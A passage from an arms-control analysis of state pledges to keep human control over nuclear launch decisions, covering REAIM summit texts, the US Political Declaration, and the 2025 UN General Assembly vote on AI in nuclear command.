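The debate over conventional weapons offers a useful start. According to a 2024 UN report cited by Su and colleagues, states think an operator needs enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, and the ability to exercise judgment, limit the task, change the objective, and interrupt or deactivate the system. The last ability does not apply to ballistic missiles, which nobody can recall after launch, so humans must exercise all their control over a nuclear strike beforehand. That control plausibly requires authority, adequate information, time, understanding and a real ability to refuse.

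Authority means that a person is entitled to decide and that no machine's output can replace that person's decision. Nearly every pledge provides for this, at least in its wording. Britain's also requires the person to be a politician.

A leader also needs evidence he can weigh, preferably from sources that do not all pass through the same program. The American pledge and the joint paper with Britain and France partly cover this with the word "informing," which guarantees that people take part in preparing the information but not that it is accurate or complete. India's promise and the Lima sentence do not guarantee that people take part in preparing it.

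No government's pledge of human control over nuclear decisions mentions how much time the person must have to decide. A president with less than ten minutes to decide still has full authority, which satisfies every one of these pledges. This problem predates AI, but the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that AI-enabled warfare will shorten the time for meaningful human judgment, and that commanders under pressure may receive lists of options written by an algorithm.

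Understanding means knowing roughly how a system reaches its results and when it tends to fail. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese scholar whom Su and colleagues cite, argues that opaque AI in nuclear control systems would make people doubt the system's decisions in an emergency. An officer who cannot question a result may ignore a true warning or obey a false one. Only "meaningful" control plausibly includes this condition, and Russia objects to "explainability," the nearest technical term.

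The ability to refuse a launch depends on a procedure that lets a person stop it, and on that person feeling able to say no and having some reason to. Requiring a human "in the loop" or "positive human actions" meets the first condition, because nothing launches unless someone acts, but it does not ensure the second. If the human is only "on the loop", the launch proceeds unless someone intervenes, so an officer who hesitates has in effect consented. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against other evidence, can remove a person's ability to refuse without any change in procedure. The distinction between procedure and personal ability also applies to American missile crews, whose system uses little AI. Each officer must turn a key, but the voting rule limits what one refusal can achieve.

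### Seven hard cases

The table applies six wordings to seven arrangements, some real and some hypothetical. The entries are plain readings of the texts, and no government has published rulings of this kind. "Unclear" means that the answer depends on a word nobody has defined.

| Arrangement | Control over the decision (US–China, India) | In the loop for informing and executing (US) | Political control (UK) | Positive human actions (US law) | Decisive involvement and judgment (Russia) | Meaningful human control (Pakistan) |
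|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer who approves every machine recommendation | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits | Unclear | Forbids |
| Pre-delegation to commanders | Permits | Permits | Probably forbids | Permits | Unclear | Permits |
| Letters of last resort | Permits | Permits | Permits, if the letter gives an instruction | Permits | Permits | Unclear |
| Leader's order goes straight to the missiles | Permits | Forbids | Permits | Forbids | Unclear | Unclear |
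| Poseidon | Permits | Permits | Unclear | Permits | Permits | Unclear |
| AI judges whether leaders are alive | Permits | Forbids, unless a person checks | Forbids | Permits | Unclear | Forbids, unless a person checks |
| AI can block a launch order | Unclear | Permits | Forbids | Permits | Unclear | Unclear |

An officer who approves every recommendation satisfies most of the wordings, because they require only that a person act. The 2022 joint paper is a little stricter than the American text, since it calls for "control" as well as "involvement." The officer's record alone does not prove that he lacks control, because the machine may have been right every time. Control depends on whether he would have rejected a bad recommendation, which a military could test by inserting false ones into exercises and counting how many he rejects.

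Pre-delegation gives subordinates authority in advance to use nuclear weapons in set circumstances. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower approved instructions that let senior American commanders use them if an attack left no time to reach him. Pre-delegation is compatible with most pledges because a human still decides. Read literally, the American texts hardly apply, since they protect the president's decisions and a general would be making this one. But pre-delegation conflicts with Britain's promise, because no minister is in control when the officer acts, even if ministers set the conditions.

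A leader could also program a computer to retaliate under set conditions and claim that he had made the decision himself, years in advance. The Lima sentence does not specify when the human decision must take place, so it would permit the computer if that claim were accepted. Unlike the computer, the commander can judge whether the circumstances have really arisen and can decline to fire. A wording that required only authority would not distinguish between them.

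Britain's letters of last resort split the conditions for human control between two people. Each new prime minister writes instructions by hand to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines, for use if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters stay sealed in a safe on board, and officials destroy them unread when the prime minister leaves office. The options reportedly include retaliating, holding back, joining an ally's forces and leaving the decision to the commander. The prime minister has authority and plenty of time but knows nothing about the war in which the letter would be used. The commander knows a little more, having tried to establish whether Britain has survived, but may have no say in the decision. If the letter leaves the choice to the commander, it pre-delegates the decision, and political control ends when the commander opens it.

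The American wordings forbid sending a leader's order automatically to the missiles, because this would remove every later chance to notice that the order was fake, illegal or mad. They forbid it even though automatic transmission would follow the leader's decision exactly and could strengthen political control, since no officer could disobey. Section 1638 allows software that only routes the order to crews, as long as the crews still act and the software does not weaken the checks on whether an order is genuine.

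Poseidon is a Russian nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, which Vladimir Putin unveiled in 2018. A person orders the launch, and the weapon then steers itself toward its target. Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, a human who had selected that target would be in the loop. A ballistic missile also flies without further orders, but it arrives within about half an hour. At 100 kilometers an hour, a torpedo would need about four days to cross 10,000 kilometers of ocean, and the war might be over by then. The American promise to keep a human in decisions to "terminate" nuclear use, which Russia has not matched, would be hard to apply to such a weapon.

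Russia told the United Nations that the control system of a weapon with AI should allow an operator or a higher system to deactivate it. Poseidon may still not meet that standard, because radio waves barely penetrate seawater and Russia has not explained publicly how it would reach the torpedo on its way. McGuire, Vaddi's former colleague, says on ChinaTalk that Washington has worried about accidental use and escalation as well as arms control compliance. American bills of 2023, which Su and colleagues describe, would have denied federal money for using an autonomous weapon "to launch a nuclear weapon." That wording probably doesn't cover a torpedo that a person launched.

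An AI might infer from silent communications and other signals that a country's leaders were dead, and authority would then pass to someone else. The AI would not choose a target or fire anything. A successor or an officer would make the launch decision, which is enough to satisfy the Lima sentence. But if the AI was wrong, a living leader would lose authority when it was most needed. The AI's finding surely counts as "critical" to informing the decision, so the 2022 American text would require a person to check it. British submarine commanders also have to judge whether their leaders are alive, but they can wait another day before deciding.

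In the last case, software could refuse to pass on a launch order because it judged the order mistaken, unlawful or forged. Most pledges require human authorization for a launch but do not say that it is sufficient. "In the loop" and "positive human actions" therefore permit a software veto, although software that kept rejecting genuine orders would conflict with section 1638. Britain's wording forbids such a veto, because ministers would no longer control the weapons. The Lima sentence could be read as forbidding or permitting it. A leader whose order software can cancel does not fully control the decision, but the sentence was presumably meant to prevent launches that no human wanted.

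Permissive action links already block nuclear launches in a simpler way, by keeping a weapon locked until someone enters the right code. They apply a fixed rule and don't assess whether the order is wise. An AI that could block orders it judged unwise would favor the "never" side of the always/never dilemma, which is that weapons must always work when properly ordered and never be used otherwise. It would also give enemies a new target, because fooling the software might disarm the country. A machine that blocked an order to stop firing would break the American promise to keep a human involved in decisions to end nuclear use.

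### What vagueness gains and costs

Leaving "human control" undefined made agreement possible. The United States and China could affirm the same sentence without revealing how their command systems work or deciding whose was closer to the ideal. A vague term also still applies when technology changes, whereas a list of banned software might be out of date within a year. Agreeing on a definition is also slow and difficult. The Geneva group spent 30 days of formal meetings over three years on autonomous weapons, and its members still disagree about what kind of control its text requires.

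The drawback is that each state can define "human control" to suit itself. Su and colleagues point out that one government may equate it with a person in the loop and another with a person on the loop. The second government could build a system that retaliates unless an officer stops it, and sincerely report that it had kept its commitment. Some experts they quote say that without benchmarks, such commitments are "little more than an illusion of safety". That seems too harsh, because even the Lima sentence rules out a machine that starts a nuclear war on its own. Scharre and Depp (2026) are closer to right in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, where they call China's agreement a valuable first step with much work still to do.

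Vague wording also makes it unclear why a state accepts the limit. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical," according to Su and colleagues, because the technology had not been fully studied. Vaddi instead regards nuclear use as a political decision that should include a president's own experience and feelings, however good the software becomes. Both men would support the same sentence today, but better technology would weaken only the commander's reason for doing so.

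States could leave the term "human control" vague and agree on particular arrangements that they will not build. This would require less disclosure than a full definition and leave each government free to organize the rest of its command system. For example, a promise that no missile will launch until a person has checked the order and acted on it would be much less ambiguous than the general term.

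## What the REAIM summits and the Political Declaration say

In 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions about their own nuclear weapons. Officials have since tried to get many more governments to support the same wording. The United States put it in a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023 but removed it before November. A summit in Seoul adopted it in 2024, but the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, left it out.

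Both summits are part of the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) series, which the Netherlands and South Korea started in The Hague in 2023. None of the texts in the table is legally binding.

| Text | Wording on nuclear weapons | Endorsers | Nuclear-armed endorsers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Political Declaration, draft, February 2023 | Human control and involvement for actions critical to nuclear decisions | None announced besides the United States | United States |
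| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | None | 57 | Include China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States |
| US Political Declaration, revised, November 2023 | None | 32 at first, 58 by the end of 2024 | Include the United Kingdom and the United States |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | As in the US draft, with a clause on disarmament | 63 | France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States |
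| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | None | 35 at the summit, 45 later | France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom |

### Two texts in The Hague

The Hague summit produced a very general joint Call to Action, in which participants promise to try to keep people "responsible and accountable" for what they decide with the help of military AI (Government of the Netherlands, 2023). Responsibility is a weaker requirement than control, because a leader could be accountable for a launch that a machine carried out by itself. ThePrint lists human control over nuclear use among the details that negotiators added later in Seoul.

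*The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law, reports that 57 governments endorsed the Call. They included every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, which the organizers had not invited. India and Israel did not endorse it. A later Reuters report, published in Dawn as *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), implies that China did not endorse the Call in 2023 either, but the journal's note was written much closer to the event, and later research from Singapore agrees with it.

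At the same summit, the US under secretary of state for arms control, Bonnie Jenkins, announced the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, an American draft that other governments could join. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists its guidelines, including that states should keep humans in control of, and involved in, every step critical to preparing or carrying out a nuclear decision. A State Department official told reporters that this was one of the draft's key aspects, according to Defense One's *US Woos Other Nations for Military-AI Ethics Pact* (2023). Officials also hoped the Declaration would show a "contrast" with what one called the more opaque policies of Russia and China.

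By late October the United States had announced no other endorsers. The nuclear sentence may have been only part of the reason, since the United States had written the draft alone and drawn mainly on Pentagon and NATO principles.

### The sentence that disappeared

On November 1, 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the Declaration, and a revised text followed. The full version in AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) does not contain the word "nuclear." In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) comment on all ten of the Declaration's measures but do not mention the deletion of the nuclear language, although Steene had helped develop the Declaration at the Pentagon.

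The explanation comes from Depp (2024), who writes in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* that many of the signatories were reluctant to agree to constraints on nuclear weapons because they thought doing so would legitimize the weapons. Palayer and Bruun (2025) give the same reason in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, but they cite Depp for it, so there is only one independent account. Neither work names a country that objected.

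Depp makes at least one error in comparing the two versions. He writes that the revision dropped a commitment to keep discussing how to implement the measures, but the November text contains such a commitment. Still, reading both versions confirms that the nuclear language was deleted. The motive he describes is also plausible, because a government that wants to abolish nuclear weapons could see a rule about how to launch them properly as acceptance that they will stay.

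The remaining measures still apply, on paper, to AI in nuclear command. They cover "military AI capabilities," which Steene and Jenks take to include decision-support systems and software that merges intelligence data. Senior officials should oversee "high-consequence applications," and a program that warns a president of incoming missiles must be one. Its users should have enough training to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. The revision added the point about automation bias, a weakness that the nuclear sentence did not mention.

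None of the Political Declaration's ten measures requires a person to authorize a nuclear launch. A state could build an automatic retaliation system, test it thoroughly, have senior officials review it and include a way to switch it off, and then argue that it had followed all ten. The introduction calls for military AI to be used "within a responsible human chain of command and control," but a government could say that the officers supervising the system met this condition.

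Depp thought the deletion would make little difference to American policy, because the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review already contained the promise. He was more concerned about other nuclear-armed states. He wanted Washington to take the sentence to the regular talks among the five nuclear powers that the Nonproliferation Treaty recognizes, and to seek similar promises from India, Pakistan and Israel. All of these states except Israel have since made some statement, but mostly separately and in different words.

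### The Seoul Blueprint

The second summit, in September 2024, restored the sentence. Paragraph 5 of the REAIM (2024) *Blueprint for Action* first stresses the need to keep AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It then says it is "especially crucial" that humans stay in control of, and involved in, every step critical to preparing or carrying out "sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment." The paragraph ends with a clause that the American draft lacked: "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons."

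That clause addresses the objection Depp reported, since it lets a government endorse human control without accepting that nuclear weapons are permanent. It is not clear whether the drafters added it for that reason, but it did not put many states off. Palayer and Bruun report that 63 states adopted the Blueprint and that 58 had endorsed the Declaration, which has no nuclear wording, by the end of the same year. The comparison is rough because the two texts differ in other ways, but it suggests that a promise about launch decisions can win broad support if the text also mentions disarmament.

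The sentence had also become weaker. In 2022 the three allies wrote that "we will maintain" human control, and the American draft changed this to say that states "should" maintain it. The Blueprint invites governments, companies, universities and others to stress how crucial human control is, but does not say who must maintain it. The word "sovereign" also leaves each nuclear decision to the state that makes it.

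Fortune (2024) and GZERO Media (2024) made the paragraph sound broader than it is by quoting it as covering "all actions … concerning nuclear weapons employment." The omitted words limit it to actions critical to informing or executing a decision, so routine software in a nuclear headquarters could fall outside it.

Even so, the Blueprint sets a higher standard for nuclear weapons than for anything else. For military AI in general, it requires only "appropriate human involvement," which lets commanders reduce the human role where they think that suitable. The nuclear paragraph does not include the qualifier "appropriate." In January 2025, the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore (RSIS, 2025) identified human control of nuclear weapons as one of three points in the Blueprint that could matter most for later rules.

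The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan were the four nuclear-armed states that endorsed the Blueprint, according to the Arms Control Association. Only Pakistan had not already promised to keep human control over nuclear launch decisions. Depp reports that it had said nothing on the subject as of March 2024.

China, India and Israel attended but did not join. China's refusal stood out because it had endorsed the Call to Action the year before. The organizers again left out Russia, this time because of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

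It is unclear why China refused. The nuclear sentence was one of several additions since The Hague, and Chinese officials had been resisting nuclear talks with Washington for months. But two months after the Seoul summit, Xi and Biden affirmed the narrower Lima sentence, so China may have objected to the breadth of the Seoul wording rather than to the principle. It may also have disliked other parts of the Blueprint, or preferred to make a nuclear statement directly with the United States.

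Later in 2024, the Netherlands and South Korea brought the Blueprint's approach to the UN General Assembly in a resolution on military AI. It received 159 votes in favour, with only Russia and North Korea against. Palayer and Bruun note that the resolution, unlike the Blueprint, does not mention weapons of mass destruction. The revised Declaration also had no sentence on nuclear weapons, and both texts were meant for a wider audience than the ones they followed.

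### What survived in A Coruña

The third summit, on February 4 and 5, 2026, was supposed to put principles into practice. None of the 28 paragraphs in the REAIM *Pathways to Action* contains the word "nuclear".

The closest passage is about decision-support systems, which should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement." This would apply to software that ranks strike options for a president. But the next sentence makes the degree of human involvement depend on the context, the task, the technology, and human factors such as training and fatigue. A government under threat of a surprise attack could therefore argue that the context called for less human involvement, while the Seoul paragraph does not allow that argument. Another passage recommends that states consider crisis-communication arrangements, which could help in a nuclear confrontation whatever its cause.

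The A Coruña text builds on the two earlier documents, encourages governments to publicize all three, and does not withdraw the Seoul wording. A state that endorsed the Seoul Blueprint is therefore still on record in favor of human control over nuclear decisions, but one that endorsed only the A Coruña text has not clearly accepted that principle.

The omission was more than an oversight, because the Global Commission on REAIM, a group of experts set up after the first summit, had recommended a binding agreement on human control over nuclear launches. The summit merely took note of the commission's report. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) argues that this is unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want anyone to set conditions on their arsenals.

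This is almost the opposite of Depp's explanation for the 2023 deletion, which was that states without nuclear weapons objected. Both explanations could be right about their own case. But the RSIS argument explains the rejection of a treaty better than the loss of a nonbinding sentence. Britain, France and Pakistan had accepted that sentence in Seoul, and all three later endorsed the A Coruña text, so it is hard to see why they would have found repeating the sentence threatening.

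The hosts may have given the subject a low priority. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's background page for the summit lists the key principles of the first two meetings as compliance with international law, human responsibility, and human judgment and control over the use of force, but does not mention the nuclear paragraph.

### Why fewer states signed

At the A Coruña summit, only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the text. RSIS counted 40 later in February, and the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45. Britain, France and Pakistan are the only nuclear-armed states on it.

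Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some governments hesitant to sign joint statements. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, suggest this is because a government unsure of its future relations with Washington will avoid endorsing principles it might oppose. They also note that the American and Chinese delegations were much smaller than in Seoul. RSIS adds that the summit took place several months late and that momentum faded in the meantime.

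Some states were also uncomfortable endorsing the text's more concrete policies, according to Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defense minister, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear that rivals will not accept the same ones.

According to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, the head of China's delegation, Li Chijiang, told the summit that "relevant weapon systems" should always remain under human control and that the United Nations should help make the rules. The same article summarizes unofficial commentary by Jin Liang, a Beijing Daily reporter, who attributes China's refusal to vague phrases such as "responsible use" and to a fear that Western states would lock in their technological lead. Jin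 also thinks the United States and China both doubted whether anyone could verify the rules.

Jin's explanation for the American refusal is less convincing. He argues that the United States did not want binding rules to slow its development of military AI, but the A Coruña text is not binding. The United States had endorsed the Blueprint, which is also nonbinding, 17 months earlier under a different president.

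The American and Chinese refusals to endorse the A Coruña text are weak evidence of either country's position on nuclear weapons, because the text did not mention them. Three months later, the Trump administration restated the American promise to keep a human in the loop. China's refusal also makes it less likely that nuclear wording alone kept it out of the Seoul agreement.

### What an endorsing state takes on

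Endorsing the Political Declaration involves more than endorsing the REAIM texts. States that endorse it undertake to implement its measures, make their commitment public, release "appropriate information" about how they carry it out, and keep meeting. Each government decides what information is appropriate. One measure requires developers to make their methods and data transparent, but only to the state's own defense personnel. Steene and Jenks stress that outsiders gain no right to inspect anything.

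The Declaration led to some practical work. In March 2024, delegates from 60 countries, including 14 observers that had not endorsed it, met near Washington for two days. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) reports that they formed three working groups. The United States and Bahrain took testing and safeguards, Canada and Portugal took training and documentation, and Austria took legal review and oversight by senior officials. No group was responsible for nuclear command. By February 2026, Horowitz and Kahn were referring to the Declaration's capacity-building as work "previously done" and suggested that REAIM take over some of it.

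The REAIM texts mostly list points that governments and others are invited to affirm, stress or consider. They set no deadlines and create no body to monitor compliance. A nuclear-armed state that endorsed the Blueprint and then automated a launch could therefore be criticized, but it would not have broken a legal obligation.

Most other endorsers have no nuclear decisions to keep under human control, but a few take part in the American warning system. Canadian officers serve in NORAD, and one of the warning radars is in Greenland, a Danish territory. If "informing" a decision includes warning work, Canada and Denmark have some direct say in whether people or software do it.

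Other states' endorsements mainly express an expectation of how nuclear-armed states should behave. If Britain, for example, began to automate part of its launch process, those governments could cite the text, which might make the step more embarrassing. Depp warned about the Declaration that talking only to those who already agree "is simply writing down an existing norm," and the same applies here. The Blueprint's nuclear paragraph would put more pressure on China, India, Israel and Russia if they had endorsed it.

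## Why nuclear-armed states did not support the UN resolution

A government that disliked the Seoul or A Coruña text could decline to endorse it, but the UN General Assembly records how each country votes. On December 1, 2025, the Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, a Mexican text on AI in nuclear command, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it, although six had already accepted in some form that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

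### What the resolution asks for

Mexico began consultations in July 2025 and submitted its draft resolution in October to the First Committee, where all UN members debate disarmament before the General Assembly takes its final vote. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta sponsored it from the start, and ten more countries joined later. Mexico told the committee that the resolution would cost nothing and create no new body.

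The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) has four operative paragraphs, which call for action. In the first, the Assembly "demands" that humans keep "control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons until those weapons are eliminated. "Demands" is a strong word for a body that can only make recommendations on such matters.

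Paragraph 2 urges nuclear-weapon states to publish, if they have not already, commitments that command systems containing AI will stay under human control and oversight and "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons." It also urges them to put these commitments into practice and to report voluntarily to "relevant forums" on how they are doing so, "without prejudice to national security." In treaty language, "nuclear-weapon states" means only the five NPT powers, so Pakistan, Israel and North Korea could argue that the paragraph does not address them. India could argue the same, although it calls itself a nuclear-weapon state.

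Paragraph 3 calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures to be worked out in disarmament bodies and at meetings of treaty parties. Paragraph 4 puts the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026.

The resolution's preamble quotes the Lima sentence that Biden and Xi affirmed and urges other states to make similar declarations. It also quotes the pledge that France, Britain and the United States made together in 2022 about actions "critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions, but attributes it only to France and Britain. Perhaps the drafters were unsure whether the Trump administration still stood by it.

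### Control over the whole command system

Paragraph 1 is broader than the Lima sentence, which applies to one decision by one leader. It covers the whole of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), from warning satellites to airborne command posts. That includes systems that contain no AI, because the paragraph describes systems with AI as "included," not as the only ones covered.

Suppose software on a communications satellite reroutes a launch order around a jammed link without human approval. This is consistent with the Lima sentence, because a human has already made the decision. Under the 2022 allied wording, whether it is allowed depends on whether choosing the route is a "critical" action. Paragraph 1 has no such qualifier, so it requires human control and oversight of the satellite link itself.

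It is unclear what that person must do. On a loose reading, an officer who runs a radar station controls it no matter how much of the work is automatic, and every nuclear-armed state could probably claim to comply already. On a strict reading, a person would have to be able to check and override each automated function, which would be impractical for equipment that works in fractions of a second. The Assembly did not choose between these readings. Switzerland voted for the text but complained that it did not address what is specific about human control of nuclear weapons, according to the UN transcript *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

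Paragraph 1 covers the systems that command nuclear weapons but does not clearly cover the weapons themselves. It might not apply to a torpedo such as Russia's Poseidon that was already under way and out of contact. Some pledges are broader in this respect, such as Britain's promise of political control "of our nuclear weapons."

### How the nine voted

The First Committee approved the draft on October 31, 2025, by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Before that, it voted separately on a preambular paragraph about the technical flaws of AI and on paragraph 4, which keeps the subject on the agenda. The table uses the official United Nations record of the committee's votes and the delegations' explanations.

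| State | Whole text | Technical flaws of AI | Return to the subject in 2026 | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Against | Against | Too little on AI's benefits |
| United Kingdom | Against | Against | Against | Same joint statement |
| France | Against | Against | Against | Same joint statement |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against | Premature; no agreed definitions; mainly for nuclear-armed states to discuss |
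| Israel | Against | Against | Against | None |
| North Korea | Against | Abstained | Abstained | None |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Overstates the risks; command systems are sensitive |
| India | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Concepts not agreed; AI could improve NC3 |
| Pakistan | Abstained | For | Abstained | Ignores risks outside NC3 and differences in secrecy |

Pakistan told the committee that it had voted for paragraph 4, but the record lists it as abstaining. In the final vote on December 1, the same six nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The other three of the nine votes against came from Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

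The committee did not vote separately on paragraph 1, the demand for human control. *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*, a tally by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, lists the United States, Britain, France and Russia as the states that requested votes on the text. Any of them could have requested one on paragraph 1. A separate vote would have forced governments to accept or reject the principle alone, which may be why no state asked for one. A vote against the resolution therefore cannot be read as a vote against human control.

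Most of America's allies abstained, including Japan, South Korea and all 29 NATO members other than the United States, Britain and France. The abstainers included the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain, the hosts of the three REAIM summits on military AI. Australia, which also relies on American nuclear protection, voted in favor.

### The allies' complaint about balance

France, the United Kingdom and the United States issued a joint *Explanation of vote* (2025) that covers nine drafts and gives this one only three sentences. The three governments write that they could not support the text because it "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, then repeat their 2022 pledge almost word for word.

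That repetition shows that the Trump administration stood by the pledge in October 2025, when outside analysts were unsure of its position. The administration did so again more than six months later, in its report to the NPT conference.

The complaint about benefits has some basis. The preamble mentions opportunities, but mainly for verifying disarmament and reducing risk. It does not mention that AI might make warning or communications more reliable, which a government modernizing its command system would presumably want to see. India made this point directly.

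Still, the complaint cannot fully explain a vote against the resolution, because other governments made it and voted differently. Australia wanted more in the text about the opportunities but voted in favor, calling it an important "demand signal" for human control (United Nations, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025). Switzerland also voted in favor, though it thought the text could have explained better how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan abstained, citing the need to balance risks and opportunities, but voted to keep the subject on the agenda, as did Belgium and Canada.

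The three nuclear powers could have abstained, as Japan did, if their main objection was too little attention to benefits. They instead voted against paragraph 4, which suggests that they also did not want the Assembly to return to the subject.

### Russia's case for talks among nuclear powers

The day before the vote, Russia urged other delegations to join it in opposing the resolution. It argued that separating the nuclear side of AI from the wider subject of strategic stability was counterproductive, and that such talks should take place "primarily among states possessing nuclear weapons potential" because the issues are so sensitive. It also called the initiative premature because governments do not agree on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means. Russia argued that without agreed terms, any commitment would be speculative and open to many interpretations.

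Russia also uses the argument about definitions against rules for military AI in general. The argument has some force here because people can read paragraph 1 very differently. But it would apply equally to Russia's own promise of "decisive" human involvement, which Russia made the following spring without defining the word.

The argument about who should take part in the talks is harder to dismiss. Only the nuclear-armed states know how their systems work, and even Australia, which supported the resolution, said that those states were ultimately responsible for managing the risks. But a nuclear war started by a false alarm would also harm countries without nuclear weapons, and the talks that Russia preferred were making no visible progress.

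### Three abstentions in Asia

China's criticism was milder than Russia's. In the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2025), China's delegate finds "commendable elements" in the draft but objects that some paragraphs overemphasize the security risks of military AI. He adds that they touch on sensitive matters such as nuclear command without adequately addressing the legitimate concerns of all parties, "particularly nuclear weapon states."

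China abstained even though the resolution quotes the sentence that Xi had affirmed a year earlier and holds it up as an example to others. When China explained its vote, it did not repeat that sentence, but referred instead to "people-centered" military AI and to keeping nuclear weapons safe, reliable and controllable. By contrast, France, Britain, the United States, India and Pakistan all restated their commitment to human control of nuclear decisions when they explained their votes. Saalman found that China's white paper of the following month also used more general language.

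Pakistan said that "only" humans should take decisions to use nuclear weapons, which is firmer than its earlier support for the principle. But it criticized the resolution as too narrow, because decision-support tools and fully autonomous systems can cause escalation in regions with nuclear weapons even if they are not part of NC3. It also criticized the resolution as too intrusive, because states differ in how much they publish about their command systems.

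These objections are compatible. Pakistan borders India, which has a larger conventional army, so it has reason both to worry about an opponent's use of AI in conventional warfare and to reveal little about its own nuclear command. A resolution limited to NC3 calls for openness about nuclear command without addressing AI in conventional warfare.

India abstained on the resolution because governments lacked a common understanding of the concepts and because it thought nobody should stigmatize a whole technology. Its delegate told the committee on November 3 that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans." India's foreign secretary made the same promise in Geneva three months later, so the Geneva promise was less of a departure than it seemed.

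Israel and North Korea did not explain their votes on this resolution, though both spoke on other nuclear resolutions. Israel is usually silent about its arsenal. North Korea is the only state whose law seems to conflict with the resolution, because it provides for an automatic strike. North Korea abstained on the two disputed paragraphs but voted against the whole text, so it must have objected to something else in it. It may have objected to the demand for human control, but it opposes many UN texts on nuclear weapons, so its vote is weak evidence of this.

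### Wording, forum or outside demand

The explanations are consistent with at least three readings of the vote. The nuclear-armed states may have disliked this particular text, they may not have wanted the United Nations to handle the subject, or they may be states that would have resisted any outside demand about their nuclear command.

The resolution's wording had faults. The paragraph on technical flaws received the least support in the committee, with 94 votes in favor. Its reference to "automation biases impacting training data and algorithmic design" is confused, because automation bias is a tendency of the people who use a system, not a defect in its data. Switzerland objected that the paragraph mixed general digital risks with those specific to AI, and that it might overstate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. But Switzerland abstained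 on the paragraph and voted for the resolution, as the nuclear-armed states could have done.

The breadth of paragraph 1 is a more serious wording problem. A government that had promised human control over a decision might reasonably refuse to promise it over every radar and radio link. China and Pakistan came close to saying this when they objected to how the resolution treated command systems. The three Western powers did not raise it, even though their pledge is limited to "critical" actions.

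Mexico had also made concessions. Egypt, which voted in favor, regretted that the text "had to give up on a considerable portion" of its ambition and that the nuclear-weapon states had still not supported it. Switzerland praised the changes for broadening support. The changes may well have helped win over other countries, but they did not win over any nuclear-armed state. This suggests that further edits would not have gained those states' support unless they had reduced the text to something like the Lima sentence.

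Other votes in the same session offer a test of the objection to the forum. On December 1 the Assembly also adopted a general resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, and decided to hold informal exchanges on it in Geneva. Britain, China, France, India and Pakistan neither opposed that resolution nor abstained on it. In the First Committee, China, France, India and Pakistan also voted for a new UN group of experts on verifying nuclear disarmament. These governments evidently accept UN discussion of military AI, and even some UN work on nuclear weapons, but they resisted a text that combined the two subjects and dealt with their own command systems.

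The forum matters more for Russia and the United States. Both voted against the general AI resolution and the expert group. The American position had hardened since the previous year, when only Russia and North Korea opposed that year's version of the AI resolution. The US delegate told the committee that the obstacle to disarmament was not "a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements" and asked sponsors of annual nuclear resolutions to submit them only every two or three years. An administration with this view would be unlikely to welcome a new agenda item, regardless of its content on AI.

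The third reading, resistance to any outside demand, explains the most but needs a qualification. No nuclear-armed state voted for paragraph 4, which would only have put the subject back on the agenda a year later, and several argued in effect that their command systems are their own business. Yet in 2024 Britain, France, Pakistan and the United States had endorsed the Seoul Blueprint, which states the principle and was written with dozens of other governments. Unlike the resolution, the Blueprint contains no demands or requests for published doctrines, and it does not put the subject on a later agenda.

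The most likely explanation is therefore that these states will promise human control, sometimes even jointly, but will not let others set the terms or check on progress. This is clearest for China, Pakistan and Russia, which came close to saying it. For the three Western powers, it is inferred from their votes, because the reason they gave is too weak to explain how they voted. Diplomats also do not always give their real reasons, and Israel and North Korea gave no reasons at all.

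### After the vote

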